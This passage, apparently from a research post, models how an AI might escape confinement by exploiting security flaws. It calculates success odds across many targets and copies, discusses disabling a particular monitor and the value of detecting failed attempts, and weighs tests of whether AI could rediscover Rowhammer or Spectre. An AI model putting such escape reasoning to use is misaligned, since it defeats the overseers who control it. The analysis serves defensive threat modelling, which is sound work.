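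The 87 per cent depends heavily on independence. If all 100 systems run the same software, and the 2 per cent is the chance that the AI finds a flaw in that software, then its chance of getting into at least one system is 2 per cent, but in that event it gets into all of them. Doubt about the AI's ability has a similar effect. Suppose we think it equally likely that the AI succeeds 4 per cent of the time and that it can't break such systems at all. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success is now

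0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.49.

Failed attempts can also have consequences. Imagine independent targets again, and suppose that each failure carries a 5 per cent risk that somebody notices and shuts the AI down for good. The AI's chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29,

and a longer list of targets hardly raises it. A defender who can't make every system strong can therefore still gain a lot by detecting attempts and responding to them. That protection is only as good as the detection, which may be poor against an attacker that is skilled at hiding.

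Human hackers already do better when they choose among many targets. According to *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, they tend to pick one program and put a lot of work into it before they have any sign that they will succeed. The paper tests a breadth-first alternative, in which teams do a little work on many programs and then concentrate on the promising ones. Teams that used this method were more effective. An AI system could apply it to thousands of programs in parallel.

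An AI that had already escaped and wanted somewhere to run could choose its target, since almost any large computer would do. An AI that had to get off its current machine, disable a particular monitor or steal one company's secrets would have to attack a specific system. The same AI could face both situations in turn, first a single hard target and then many easy ones, which is a reason to put most of the defensive effort into protecting the hard target.

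Running many copies of an AI can also have much the same effect as letting it choose its target. If a thousand companies each keep a copy of the same AI on a guarded computer, no copy can pick its target, but only one has to get out. The copies would think alike, and many of the computers would run the same software, so their chances of escaping would be far from independent. But some companies would set up their computers less carefully than others, and whether any copy escapes might depend on the most careless company.

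### Could an AI have found Rowhammer?

All of these comparisons depend on a guess about how good an AI is at finding unknown attack classes. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, proposed measuring this by working out how hard it would have been for AI systems to discover and use Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown if people had not discovered them yet, and how useful the attacks would have been. He did not think the analysis would be easy, but he could imagine the answer being obvious, one way or the other, to anyone who took it seriously.

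The main obstacle, which readers saw at once, is that AI models learn from text that includes thousands of explanations of Rowhammer and Spectre. A model that proposes flipping bits by reading memory quickly may just be repeating its training data. One reader suggested using models from before the discoveries, but another replied that the famous flaws are older than modern language models.

Someone could train a model only on text from before 2014. It would have less to learn from than current models do, so it might fail only because it had too little training data. The experimenters would also have to remove any later documents misdated to before 2014. If the model succeeded, they would have to check how much of the answer had already been published. For Spectre, the 1995 warning about timing leaks through the cache would belong in the training text, because the researchers of 2018 could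 have read it too.

Another suggestion was to use obscure flaws, on the assumption that a model knows less about them. A third was to build artificial systems with hidden flaws of graded difficulty. The builder of such a system knows its planted flaws, and these may be easier to find than unintended ones. It is also hard to plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

Several readers disagreed about which part would be hard. One considered the work fairly easy to automate, given detailed enough descriptions of the hardware. Another thought these attacks took reasoning from first principles, and that nobody would find them by collecting data from a processor and looking for patterns. Rowhammer seems to have needed both reasoning and measurement, so a fair test would have to let the model run experiments on memory chips.

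Nobody appears to have published an attempt at Habryka's test with Rowhammer, Spectre or Meltdown. An easier test would use hardware attacks that researchers disclosed after a model's training ended, such as VMScape for a model from early 2025. The model could not have seen these attacks in training, but VMScape is a new variety of Spectre, so finding it would show only that the model can extend a known class of attack. The quantum attack on lattice problems that Anthropic's model found in 2026 is better evidence of originality, because the model had no published solution to remember. However, that attack was a mathematical result, so the model needed no laboratory to find it.

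A forecast needs estimates of both how often an AI finds an attack class when one exists and how many of today's machines are vulnerable to a class not yet discovered. Even a perfect version of the test would measure only the first, because the experimenters would choose machines already known to be vulnerable.

The result would still make an AI's failures much more informative. Suppose an AI rediscovers eight of ten historical attack classes, and that we give even odds that a certain new processor has an undiscovered one of similar difficulty. The AI then searches the processor and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the processor has such a flaw falls from 50 per cent to

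(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If the AI had rediscovered only one of the ten, the same failed search would lower the chance only to about 47 per cent.
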